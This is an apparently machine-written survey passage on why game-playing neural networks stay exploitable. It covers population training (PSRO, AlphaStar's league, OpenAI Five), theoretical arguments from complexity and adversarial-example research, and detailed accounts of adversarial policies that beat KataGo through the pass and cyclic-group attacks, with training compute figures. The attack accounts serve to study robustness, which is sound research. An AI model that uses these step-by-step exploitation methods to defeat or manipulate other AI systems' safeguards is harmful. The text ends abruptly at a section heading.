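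The proof requires exact best responses, which PSRO doesn't have. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning may fail to find a good response, especially in a complex task. The loop can then stall while the mix is still exploitable, much as the chess adversary of Timbers and colleagues stalled. PSRO is also slow because it has to play every pairing of networks, and 100 networks on each side make 10,000 pairings. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the main demand on compute.

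### How many opponents are enough

The guarantee that double oracle converges in a finite number of rounds is weak. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the algorithm has to go through all of a game's strategies. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 of them.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed small games in which something close to this happens. In one, two players secretly choose whole numbers. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Perfect play is to choose the highest number allowed. But if the highest number in the players' sets is 7, the best response is 8, which scores 2, while anything larger scores 1, so double oracle adds one number at a time.

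If the players enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time and without seeing each other's digits, the game's size grows in proportion to the number of digits, but the number of rounds doubles with each digit added. With 30 digits, there are about a billion numbers to climb through.

Zhang and Sandholm write that in practice the algorithm tends to need only tens or hundreds of rounds to produce strong play, even in very large games such as StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a short version of the board game Stratego. However, an agent that plays well can still be highly exploitable, and the gap between theory and practice has yet to be explained.

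*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictures the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is very wide in the middle, where players of moderate skill have many styles that counter one another. It narrows towards the tip, where nearly all styles lose to the few best ones.

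"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the spinning top is wide, meaning that many strategies of similar skill can beat one another in cycles. In Go, two players could each fill their own half of the board in an order that encodes a message of about 1,000 bits. Each strategy could use this message to identify itself, then resign or play to win depending on which opponent it recognised. This allows any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2^1000 strategies, though all of them would be terrible at Go.

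The argument for populations is easiest to see if strategies fall into layers and every strategy beats everything in the layers below its own. Suppose a population includes every strategy in some layer, and training finds a new strategy that beats the whole population. The new strategy must come from a higher layer, because strategies in lower layers lose to the population, and a strategy in the same layer would already be a member and have to beat itself. Layers get smaller towards the top, so a population big enough to hold the widest layer on its way up can keep improving all the way. Developers can also start above the widest layer, for example by training an agent to imitate human experts.

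Czarnecki and colleagues tested how population size affects training, using about 1,000 agents for each of a range of games. Most of the agents were tree-search programs of varying depth. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among the same strategies. Populations above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost every game, but no size was enough in an artificial game built entirely out of cycles.

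The strongest of 1,000 sampled agents could still lose to a strategy outside the sample, so this experiment measures skill more than exploitability. It is also not possible to work out the necessary population size in advance. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that this would require searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game instead.

The strict layered version of the theory also has a direct counterexample. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo, human amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats human amateurs. A cycle cannot cross layers, so a single layer would have to stretch from amateur to superhuman play. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version, in which one group of strategies only has to outperform another as a whole. They accept that cycles may trouble learning algorithms much more than people, because an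 algorithm can produce an agent that beats its training opponents and is still very exploitable. The spinning top may be narrow near perfect play, but trained networks can be superhuman and still far from perfect.

### Measuring the effect of population size

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested whether training against a larger population makes an agent harder to exploit. Earlier work had trained victims against a single adversary, which protected them from that adversary but not from a newly trained one. Czempin and Gleave instead trained each victim against a population of n opponents, which had the same design but different random starting points and kept learning alongside the victim. They then froze the victim and trained new adversaries against it.

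In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. On average, victims trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million. When victims trained against a population of 80, adversaries needed almost twice as long. The results were noisy, and some self-play victims were robust without population training. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims too, on average.

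The defence trained all 80 opponents for as long as the victim, so it took 81 times as many steps as self-play. If steps are a fair measure of compute, attacking the self-play victim took up to 60% as much compute as training it (15 million steps versus 25 million). For the population of 80, the figure was only about 1.5% (30 million versus just over 2 billion). The attack therefore needed more compute in absolute terms but much less relative to the defence. This is the opposite of what the shrinking-debt view predicts about the attacker's share, though the result comes from one small game and a deliberately simple method.

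The defense worked better in their other game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. Training against two opponents made the second player much more robust, and new adversaries then needed at least as many training steps to exploit it as it had trained for itself. Training against sixteen opponents worked no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that two are enough because Simple Push has only a handful of basic strategies.

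The attack on Simple Push worked only after the researchers added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless messages, which a perfect player would ignore. Adversaries learned to confuse the victim when there were 50 or 100 possible messages, but not when there were 10.

### StarCraft and Dota 2

The largest experiment in population training produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

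AlphaStar trained in a "league" with three kinds of agent. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, played against themselves and past members of the league, with extra games against opponents that often beat them. Three "main exploiters" played only the current main agents, to find weaknesses in them. Six "league exploiters" trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. The developers periodically reset the exploiters to an agent that imitated human games, so that they would find new weaknesses. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 chips for 44 days. Nine of them were exploiters, so three quarters of this hardware was used to train agents to find weaknesses in others.

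Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters in a simplified setup with one map and one race. To measure exploitability, they had leagues compete, each using its best mix of players against the other. A league of main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised this to 35%, and adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. The main agents' ratings also rose, from 1,540 to 1,693 and then 1,824. These results only compare leagues with each other, so they don't measure how much a new adversary could win.

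During the full training run, the main exploiters did worse and worse against the main agents. This suggests that the main agents were becoming more robust, although failed attacks are weak evidence here too. In its public games, AlphaStar played anonymously against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system, and Vinyals and colleagues say that these games did not measure how exploitable it would be if people could play it repeatedly.

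OpenAI did let people play its agent, OpenAI Five, repeatedly. The agent played Dota 2, a team game with five players on each side, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, using mostly plain self-play. It played against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest, with randomised characters and items to add variety.

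A few days after the championship match, OpenAI opened the agent to the public for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts the 3,140 games that human teams abandoned as wins, and without them the win rate was 99.0%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won any games. They won 42 in total, so between one and 13 of them won more than once. Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five as an example of the problems with this kind of training.

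Teams played just over two games each on average, which is very little practice, and nobody trained an adversary against the agent. The public games show that exploits were rare enough that most teams did not find one by chance. In the successful KataGo attack, by contrast, the adversary could play a fixed victim as many times as its developers' resources allowed.

### Compute or diversity of opponents

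The effects of compute and opponent diversity are hard to separate, because every extra opponent takes compute to train. Where the experiments allow a comparison, diversity seems to have reduced exploitability more than compute did.

The clearest case is another of AlphaStar's small-scale tests, in which pure self-play reached almost the same rating as a mixture of self-play and games against past versions (1,519 compared with 1,540) with the same limit on training steps. But the pure self-play agent's win rate against the past version it handled worst averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that included past opponents. Choosing opponents differently therefore made the agent more robust with almost no effect on its rating. Human games were another important source of variety. Without them, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149, because the agents were very unlikely to discover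 new strategies by trial and error.

The Simple Push results support the same conclusion. Going from two opponents to sixteen increased training compute more than fivefold and made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave also note that running self-play for longer usually doesn't help once an agent has converged, whereas a population at least gives the developer a way to use extra compute.

Population training cannot work in a game like Go if the number of opponents an agent needs grows with the number of possible positions. Czempin and Gleave think it more likely that the number depends on how many broad strategies a game has, which could be small even in a very large game. The spinning-top picture supports this view, at least for near-perfect players. The scoring exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in Go fits it less well, because the exploit relied on one mistaken evaluation of nearly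 full boards and had little to do with any broad strategy. A population would have helped only if one of its members had happened to steer the game to such a position.

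## Do finite networks always leave gaps? The theoretical arguments

Five theoretical arguments address whether a network of limited size must always have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. None proves that it must for Go on an ordinary board. The most persuasive one explains why self-play tends to leave gaps, but it concerns the positions a network trains on and does not show that networks are too small to play well.

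### Counting strategies

*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the standard 19×19 board, about 2.08 × 10^170. A complete strategy has to specify a move for each of them. If there are 10^170 positions with 100 legal moves each, it takes about 7 × 10^170 bits to identify one strategy among all the possible ones. A network with 100 million 16-bit parameters has only 1.6 × 10^9 bits, so it can represent almost none of the possible strategies.

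This doesn't show that the network must play badly somewhere, because almost all of those strategies are terrible and a player needs only one good one. That one may be short. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. With 170 heaps of up to nine tokens each, Nim has 10^170 positions, about as many as Go. Yet a simple rule gives perfect play:

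1. Write the size of each heap in binary.
2. Combine the numbers with "exclusive or", which puts a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column.
3. If the result is not zero, make a move that turns it into zero. If it is already zero, every move loses against perfect play.

Heaps of 3, 5 and 7 are 011, 101 and 111 in binary, and they combine to 001. Taking one token from the heap of 7 leaves 011, 101 and 110, which combine to 000, so this move wins. As Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, point out, the rule is fast even when the heaps are very large. (Networks have trouble learning it, so a short perfect strategy can exist without training finding it.)

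Go probably has no rule as tidy as this. But perfect play still has a short description, because a small program could in principle solve the game by working backwards, though it would take far too long to run. Counting the possible strategies therefore cannot settle the important question, which is whether some calculation fast enough to run on every move plays well.

A strategy also needs good moves only for positions that can arise when the player follows it. A game with 20 turns and ten options on each can go 10^20 ways, but a player with a fixed strategy can face only 10^10 of them, because only the opponent's ten turns can vary.

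Some huge games, such as Nim, have short solutions, but that is no evidence that Go has one. In Hex, players take turns claiming cells on a board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra cell is never a disadvantage. But the proof doesn't show what the winning moves are.

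### How many strategies a random mix needs

In poker and other games with hidden information, good players have to randomise. An optimal mix might include an enormous number of pure strategies (complete plans that leave nothing to chance). Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a much smaller mix is nearly as good, a result that Ingo Althöfer reached independently. If the opponent has N pure strategies, a player can get within ε of the game's value by choosing at random from k pure strategies, where

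k ≥ ln N / (2ε²)

and ε is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst payoffs.

The proof uses k pure strategies drawn at random from an optimal mix. Against any one of the opponent's strategies, their average result is likely to be close to that of the full mix. The chance that it falls short by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). When k is larger than the bound, this chance is less than 1/N, so the expected number of opposing strategies that cause such a shortfall is below one. At least one draw must therefore fall short by less than ε against every opposing strategy.

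Because k grows with the logarithm of N, it stays small for moderately large games. With ε at 0.1, k is 691 when the opponent has a million pure strategies and only 1,037 when it has a billion. But the number of pure strategies in Go is exponential in the number of positions. With 100 moves in each of 10^170 positions, ln N is 4.6 × 10^170 and k is 2.3 × 10^172, which is more than the number of positions. Each of those k strategies would also have to specify a move for every position.

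The bound is a poor guide to what Go requires, because one pure strategy is enough for perfect play in a game without hidden information. Even for tic-tac-toe, which has 10^567 strategies, the formula gives about 65,000.

The theorem becomes more useful if N counts only the opponents that an attacker could build, as when Lipton and Young apply it to opponents of limited size. Suppose a Go developer and an attacker both use networks with ten million 16-bit parameters and the same search, and they draw lots for colours. There are at most 2^(1.6 × 10^8) such networks. Both sides choose from the same set, so neither has an advantage, and the value of the game is a 50% win rate. The theorem implies that some collection of about 5.5 billion of these networks wins at least 40% of its games against every network of the same size, provided the developer picks one from the collection at random before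 each game.

Storing this collection would take about 110 petabytes, and the proof gives no method for finding it and no guarantee against larger attackers. But it does show that a finite player built from networks can avoid losing badly to any attacker of a given size. The number needed in practice may be far smaller, as it was in Czempin and Gleave's Simple Push experiment, where two training opponents were enough.

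### Worst-case complexity

Another argument is that perfect Go requires too much computation for any network. Tromp and Farnebäck recount that Robson proved in 1983 that Go on n-by-n boards is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which stops a player from immediately recapturing a stone if that would restore the previous position. This means Go is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Any method that correctly identifies the winner in every position must take exponentially longer in the worst case as the board grows.

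Proofs that Go is computationally hard construct positions that imitate a computation, so that determining which player wins also determines the computation's result. In *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson* (2018), Saffidine attributes the hardness to captures and to play on previously occupied points, including ko fights. Ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board by threatening to capture it on every move, are enough to prove only a weaker result, PSPACE-hardness.

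PSPACE-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if P and PSPACE are different classes of problem, which is unproved. Such assumptions can turn out to be false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many hardness results depended, in October 2026. Robson's theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption, and Demaine and Hearn count results of this type among the few true lower bounds in the field.

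The theorem does show that some networks have gaps. If a network uses the same parameters for every board size, and its computation grows only polynomially with the size of the board, it must misjudge some positions on large enough boards.

But the theorem puts no limit on how fast correct play can be on a 19×19 board, or on any other single size. A method that takes 2^(n/10) seconds has exponential running time, yet it needs less than four seconds for n = 19. At n = 1,000 it would need about 10^30 seconds. The theorem also allows for a table of correct answers for the 19×19 board, which nobody could build but which would be quick to consult. A network trained for a single board size can likewise do long computations during training and save the results in its parameters.

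The positions in such proofs are also highly artificial. To solve the problem, a method has to judge all of them correctly, but a player only has to avoid mistakes in positions an opponent can bring about.

### Average error and the worst case

A network can have a tiny average error over its training positions and still be highly exploitable, because an opponent chooses which positions to aim for.

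In a game without hidden information, each position has a true value, the result of perfect play from there. A move's error is the amount of value it gives away. Since a player's own errors lower the value for that player and the opponent's errors raise it, the player's result falls short of the game's value by the player's total error minus the opponent's. Exploitability is therefore at most the player's average total error per game against whichever opponent causes the most error.

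Suppose that a network misplays one type of position, always turning a win into a loss, and that this type makes up one in 10^9 of the positions in self-play. Ten million games of 300 moves contain three billion positions, so the type should appear about three times, with a 5% chance that it never appears. The flaw adds a billionth to the average error, and in games like those of self-play the network would lose about one game in 3.3 million because of it.

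Suppose a network loses from a type of position that arises whenever its opponent plays three particular moves, each of which a copy of the network would choose once in a thousand opportunities. The position is a one-in-a-billion event in self-play, but an adversary can play the three moves in every game and win each time. If one of the three moves had to come from the network itself, the adversary would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts. The rarity of a position therefore protects the network when it depends on chance or on the network's own choices, but not when it depends on the opponent's.

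More training would eventually fix this flaw. A thousand times as many games would contain about 3,000 examples, probably enough to learn from. But a flaw that takes four unusual moves to reach would then appear only about three times. An attacker searching blindly among 250 possible moves might have to try up to 250 times as many sequences to find this longer one. In this simple model, each additional unusual move multiplies the training compute by 1,000 and the attack compute by at most 250. Attacks therefore require more compute, but that compute falls at least fourfold as a fraction of training compute with each added move.

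Real training and real attacks are both more efficient than in this model, because networks can learn the right response to a rare position from similar ones, and an adversary can learn from partial success. The model shows only that the attacker's share can fall even as attacks require more resources, whereas the shrinking-debt view predicts that the share will rise.

The argument also assumes that developers train only on ordinary self-play. CFR+ covered every decision point in limit hold'em, and DeepStack trained on random situations that good players would rarely reach. A developer who trains on the right rare positions can remove flaws that self-play would miss. KataGo's best-known flaw involves cyclic groups (connected stones that form a ring around other stones), which rarely appear in its self-play. But someone has to know that such positions matter before developers can add them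 to the training data.

### The approximation error in Deep CFR

The theory of Deep CFR, the neural-network version of CFR, quantifies this problem. On each iteration, the algorithm plays through a sample of the game and records regrets at the decision points it reaches. It then trains a network from scratch to predict the regrets, using the samples stored from all iterations so far.

Brown and colleagues proved that, with high probability and enough memory for samples, a player's average regret after a very large number of iterations is at most

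4 · N · √(A · Δ · ε)

As in the bound for ordinary CFR, N is the number of decision points, A is the largest number of actions and Δ is the payoff range. The new term, ε, is how much the network's mean squared error on the stored samples exceeds the lowest error any function could achieve. The number of iterations does not appear in this part of the bound, so running the algorithm for longer cannot reduce it.

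The factor N is large because a small average error could be concentrated at the decision points where it does the most damage. Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round and has over a billion decision points. If each player has half of them and no decision has more than three actions, guaranteeing an exploitability of 1 mbb/g would require ε to be below 10^−25, which is far smaller than any network trained in practice achieves.

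Deep CFR did far better than the guarantee. A network with 98,948 parameters, about one for every 10,000 decision points, reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/g summed over both seats. A tabular method that sorted the decision points into 3.6 million groups did about as well. Good strategies for this game are evidently quite compressible, which supports the reply to the counting argument.

Exploitability also changed with compute much as the theory suggests. The algorithm needed more iterations to reach the same exploitability when it sampled fewer games per iteration. Training the network for fewer steps on each iteration made exploitability level off at a higher value. Larger networks lowered the final value, but only up to a certain size. A developer who used extra compute only to run more iterations would therefore have stopped reducing exploitability, even though training each network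 for longer could still have helped.

How the algorithm uses the network's estimates also matters. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright, 2019) compared two rules for turning estimated regrets into action probabilities. The usual rule, which ignores negative regrets, worked better when the approximation error was small, but a smoother rule that gives every action some probability could do better when the error was large.

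Deep CFR's bound is an upper limit, so it does not prove that any exploitability must remain. It allows exploitability to reach zero if the network's excess error does. Under some conditions, regret also vanishes despite approximation error, and *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) extends an earlier theorem giving such conditions to a wider class of algorithms.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

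The strongest claims that networks must have gaps come from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that for some kinds of data, no classifier, however large, can avoid adversarial examples.

Their simplest theorem is about points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Consider a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. A random point from this class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

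1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where V compares the density of the class at its densest point with the density of points spread evenly over the sphere.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, a fact about high-dimensional geometry. The other labels cover at least half of the sphere. Among regions covering half the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points within a distance ε of it. But in many dimensions, nearly the whole sphere is within ε of any half-sphere, so hardly any points are safe. With 3,001 dimensions, an ε of 0.1 and evenly spread data, at most about two points in ten million are safe.

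*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes this argument, in which any change of label counts, from one in which the classifier must mislabel the altered input. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) takes the second approach and shows that no classifier with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can be robust on concentrated data.

Lowering the error rate helps little. On the same sphere, if the classifier is wrong on 1% of points, half of all points lie within about 0.04 of a mistake, even when the mistakes are arranged as favourably as possible. At one error per billion points, that distance rises to only 0.11. This resembles the claim that training makes errors rarer without making them much harder to reach.

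All of this depends on the data being spread out. In the example above, the guarantee disappears if the class is more than about five million times denser at its peak than evenly spread data would be, which is not extreme in thousands of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data put a large share of their probability into regions of very small volume. Natural images may well be concentrated in this way, since most random arrangements of pixels look like noise.

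Shafahi and colleagues show that more dimensions alone do not make classifiers easier to fool. Enlarging images of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels adds many dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool when the size of the allowed change grows in proportion. Photographs with about 3,000 dimensions were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with a similar number, which they attribute to the photographs being more complex and spread out. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated how concentrated real image datasets are and concluded that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable.

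The theorems transfer poorly to Go. They assume that the attacker can move an input a short distance in any direction. An attacker in Go can reach a position only through legal moves, while the opponent replies, but does not have to stay close to a normal position.

A small change to an image usually leaves the correct label the same, but in Go one extra stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. A network may therefore be right to give different outputs for two nearly identical boards.

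Shafahi and colleagues also have a theorem for attackers who change only a few pixels, which is closer to adding or removing stones. For evenly spread data with 361 coordinates, one for each point on a Go board, the attacker must be able to change 44 coordinates before the theorem guarantees that 99% of inputs are vulnerable. Changing 44 points on the board makes a completely different position, and positions in real games are far from evenly spread.

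### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the maximum rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A network with a small L cannot change its output sharply when someone alters the input slightly.

For n training examples with d dimensions each and a network with p parameters, they proved that fitting noisy data more closely than the noise level requires L to be at least of the order of

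√(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits. Ordinary fitting needs about n parameters, but smooth fitting needs about nd. Below that, halving L takes four times as many parameters.

A smooth function of many variables is close to its average almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a set of random labels. The chance that a particular function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n d-dimensional examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with more parameters can represent more functions, so it is more likely to include one that fits. The logarithm of the number of distinct functions grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, p, so a fit becomes likely only when p reaches about nd/L².

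Unlike the results on unavoidable adversarial examples, this result gives a finite network size at which the obstacle disappears. Bubeck and Sellke describe a construction that fits the data smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters. They also make what they call a highly speculative comparison between the law and earlier experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits. In those experiments, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law suggests between one and ten million parameters, if the images really vary in 15 to 150 dimensions. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, it suggests 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, whereas the networks researchers had trained for robustness had 10^8 to 10^9.

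Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the original proof's assumption about how the data are concentrated. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other cases, data in which each example depends on the one before, as successive positions in a game do.

The larger obstacle to applying the law to games is that it treats smoothness as desirable, while good Go play sometimes requires very different answers for similar boards. A smooth network could also be wrong about a whole family of positions, and an attacker could exploit that without finding a sudden jump in its output.

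The law also requires noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that without noise, even a small class of functions might contain one that is both smooth and perfectly accurate. The true value of a Go position has no noise, but the game results that train KataGo's value output do, because either player may blunder later. Even so, a network can predict the average result well without fitting each individual result, and the law does not apply to a network that does only that. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that similar laws hold without noise, but expect that proving them would require studying how networks learn as well as what they can represent.

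## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The theoretical arguments don't settle whether a very strong program has weaknesses that anyone could find in practice, but experiments have settled this for Go. Wang and colleagues found two such weaknesses in KataGo by training adversaries, and people have since used one of them to beat several superhuman programs.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. A single stone away from the edge has four liberties, so capturing it takes four stones.

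An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it, and a stone played into either one would have no liberties. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, unless it can first capture some of the stones around it. Players usually leave dead stones where they are, since capturing them would waste moves.

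A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments.

Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs cannot negotiate, so they generally use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. KataGo's version first removes stones that would be lost even if the opponent passed for the rest of the game. All other stones stay, and neither player scores an empty area that touches both colours.

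### Earlier attacks on simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that an opponent can beat a self-play agent without being good at the game. In one of the paper's games, a simulated humanoid runs for a finish line while another tries to block it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time by lying on the ground in contorted positions, which made the runner fall over without being touched. The adversary had trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

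To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but beat the adversary in 99%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough.

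Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

These robots were much less capable than people, and a small error in movement can make a humanoid fall. A far stronger agent might not have had such weaknesses. In the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a researcher on the KataGo attack recalls that about half the people who commented on the plan thought it was extremely unlikely to succeed, while the rest thought such weaknesses were too obvious to be worth demonstrating.

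### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method by having the adversary play against a fixed version of KataGo instead of copies of itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but they did not use its internal parameters.

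They also had to change the tree search. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies, but the adversary's network would predict KataGo's replies badly. So whenever the search reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew a move from KataGo's policy output. This ignores KataGo's own search, so it underestimates KataGo at stronger settings. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at these positions, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

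The adversary's network started from random values, so at first it lost almost every game. The chess adversary of Timbers and colleagues had stalled because it never won. KataGo's training method helped here because it also teaches the network to predict details such as who will own each point, so the network can learn even from lost games. A curriculum of increasingly strong victims also helped. In the more successful of the researchers' two attacks, the curriculum began with a weak early version of KataGo and went through eleven versions without search. The newest version then searched with 2 visits per move, then 4, and so on up to 131,072. The adversary moved on to the next stage each time its win rate passed a threshold, 50% at first and 75% later.

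The adversary's own network was small, and evaluating a position with it took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network required. However, the adversary's search also had to run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

### The pass attack

The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

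The adversary wins by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and leaves a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for the empty points in its much larger area because they touch stones of both colours.

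In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, and it predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points. It lost one move later, by an average of 86 points.

Timbers and colleagues' Go adversary had exploited a similar error. In one case, enough search lowered their program's estimate for the final pass from 1 (a certain win) to 0.23, but the search had already visited the pass so many times that the program chose it anyway.

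The pass attack was easy to stop. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost every game. A little search also worked. Even when the adversary used the more accurate model of KataGo, its win rate fell from 88% to 8% when KataGo's search increased from 8 visits to 16.

Training had already reduced a cruder form of the weakness. An older version of KataGo without search lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves, and every game to one that played randomly around the edge of the board. The newest version did much better, although the edge strategy still won 45% of games as White. This fits the view that self-play removes the easiest exploits first.

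### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. Progress was so slow that they considered cancelling the run, but they continued partly because they had idle processors. A few days later, the win rate began to climb. If they had stopped, the failed attack might have looked like evidence that the patch had made KataGo secure.

The adversary's method changed as it trained. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, but it still won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search. Its results against a much weaker early version of KataGo got worse. That version seems to have survived by making many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked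 cyclic groups, and by about 500 million it was beating KataGo with search as well.

The attack starts with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties. The ring can be captured like any other group, but KataGo badly overestimates how safe it is.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team, describes a typical game in *Game analysis*. KataGo played Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened with poor moves, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, as a strong human player would have. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere, it stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this made it easier for the adversary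 to play in the centre later, because KataGo was so strong there that it often did not respond.

On move 74, the adversary began using its "dead" stones to help encircle KataGo's. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a ring, and the adversary gradually closed in around it. KataGo had its last chance to save the ring on move 189. A player with a few months' experience might have found a move that saved it and won the game by a huge margin, but KataGo played elsewhere. The adversary captured the ring and won by 83.5 points.

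KataGo often detects the danger only just before the capture. In another game, with KataGo using 4,096 visits, its estimated chance of winning fell from 91% to under 1% between two of its turns. The estimate then jumped back above 99% and swung between these extremes again before KataGo lost the ring on move 273.

By Wang and colleagues' estimate, this KataGo network is superhuman with more than about 128 visits. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched one. It used only 600 visits itself, and it still won most games when KataGo had ten million. The table shows how its results against the patched version at 4,096 visits improved with training:

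| Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

If success means winning half the games, the adversary needed at most 4.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. The true figure is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues used a low estimate of KataGo's training compute. Most of the adversary's compute went into running KataGo's search in the later stages of the curriculum. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo did.

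These figures show that, after this much self-play training, attacking KataGo still took much less compute than training it. They cover an attack on one program at one stage of its development, so they don't show whether the attack's compute, as a share of the program's training compute, rises or falls as programs get more training.

### Human players and other Go programs

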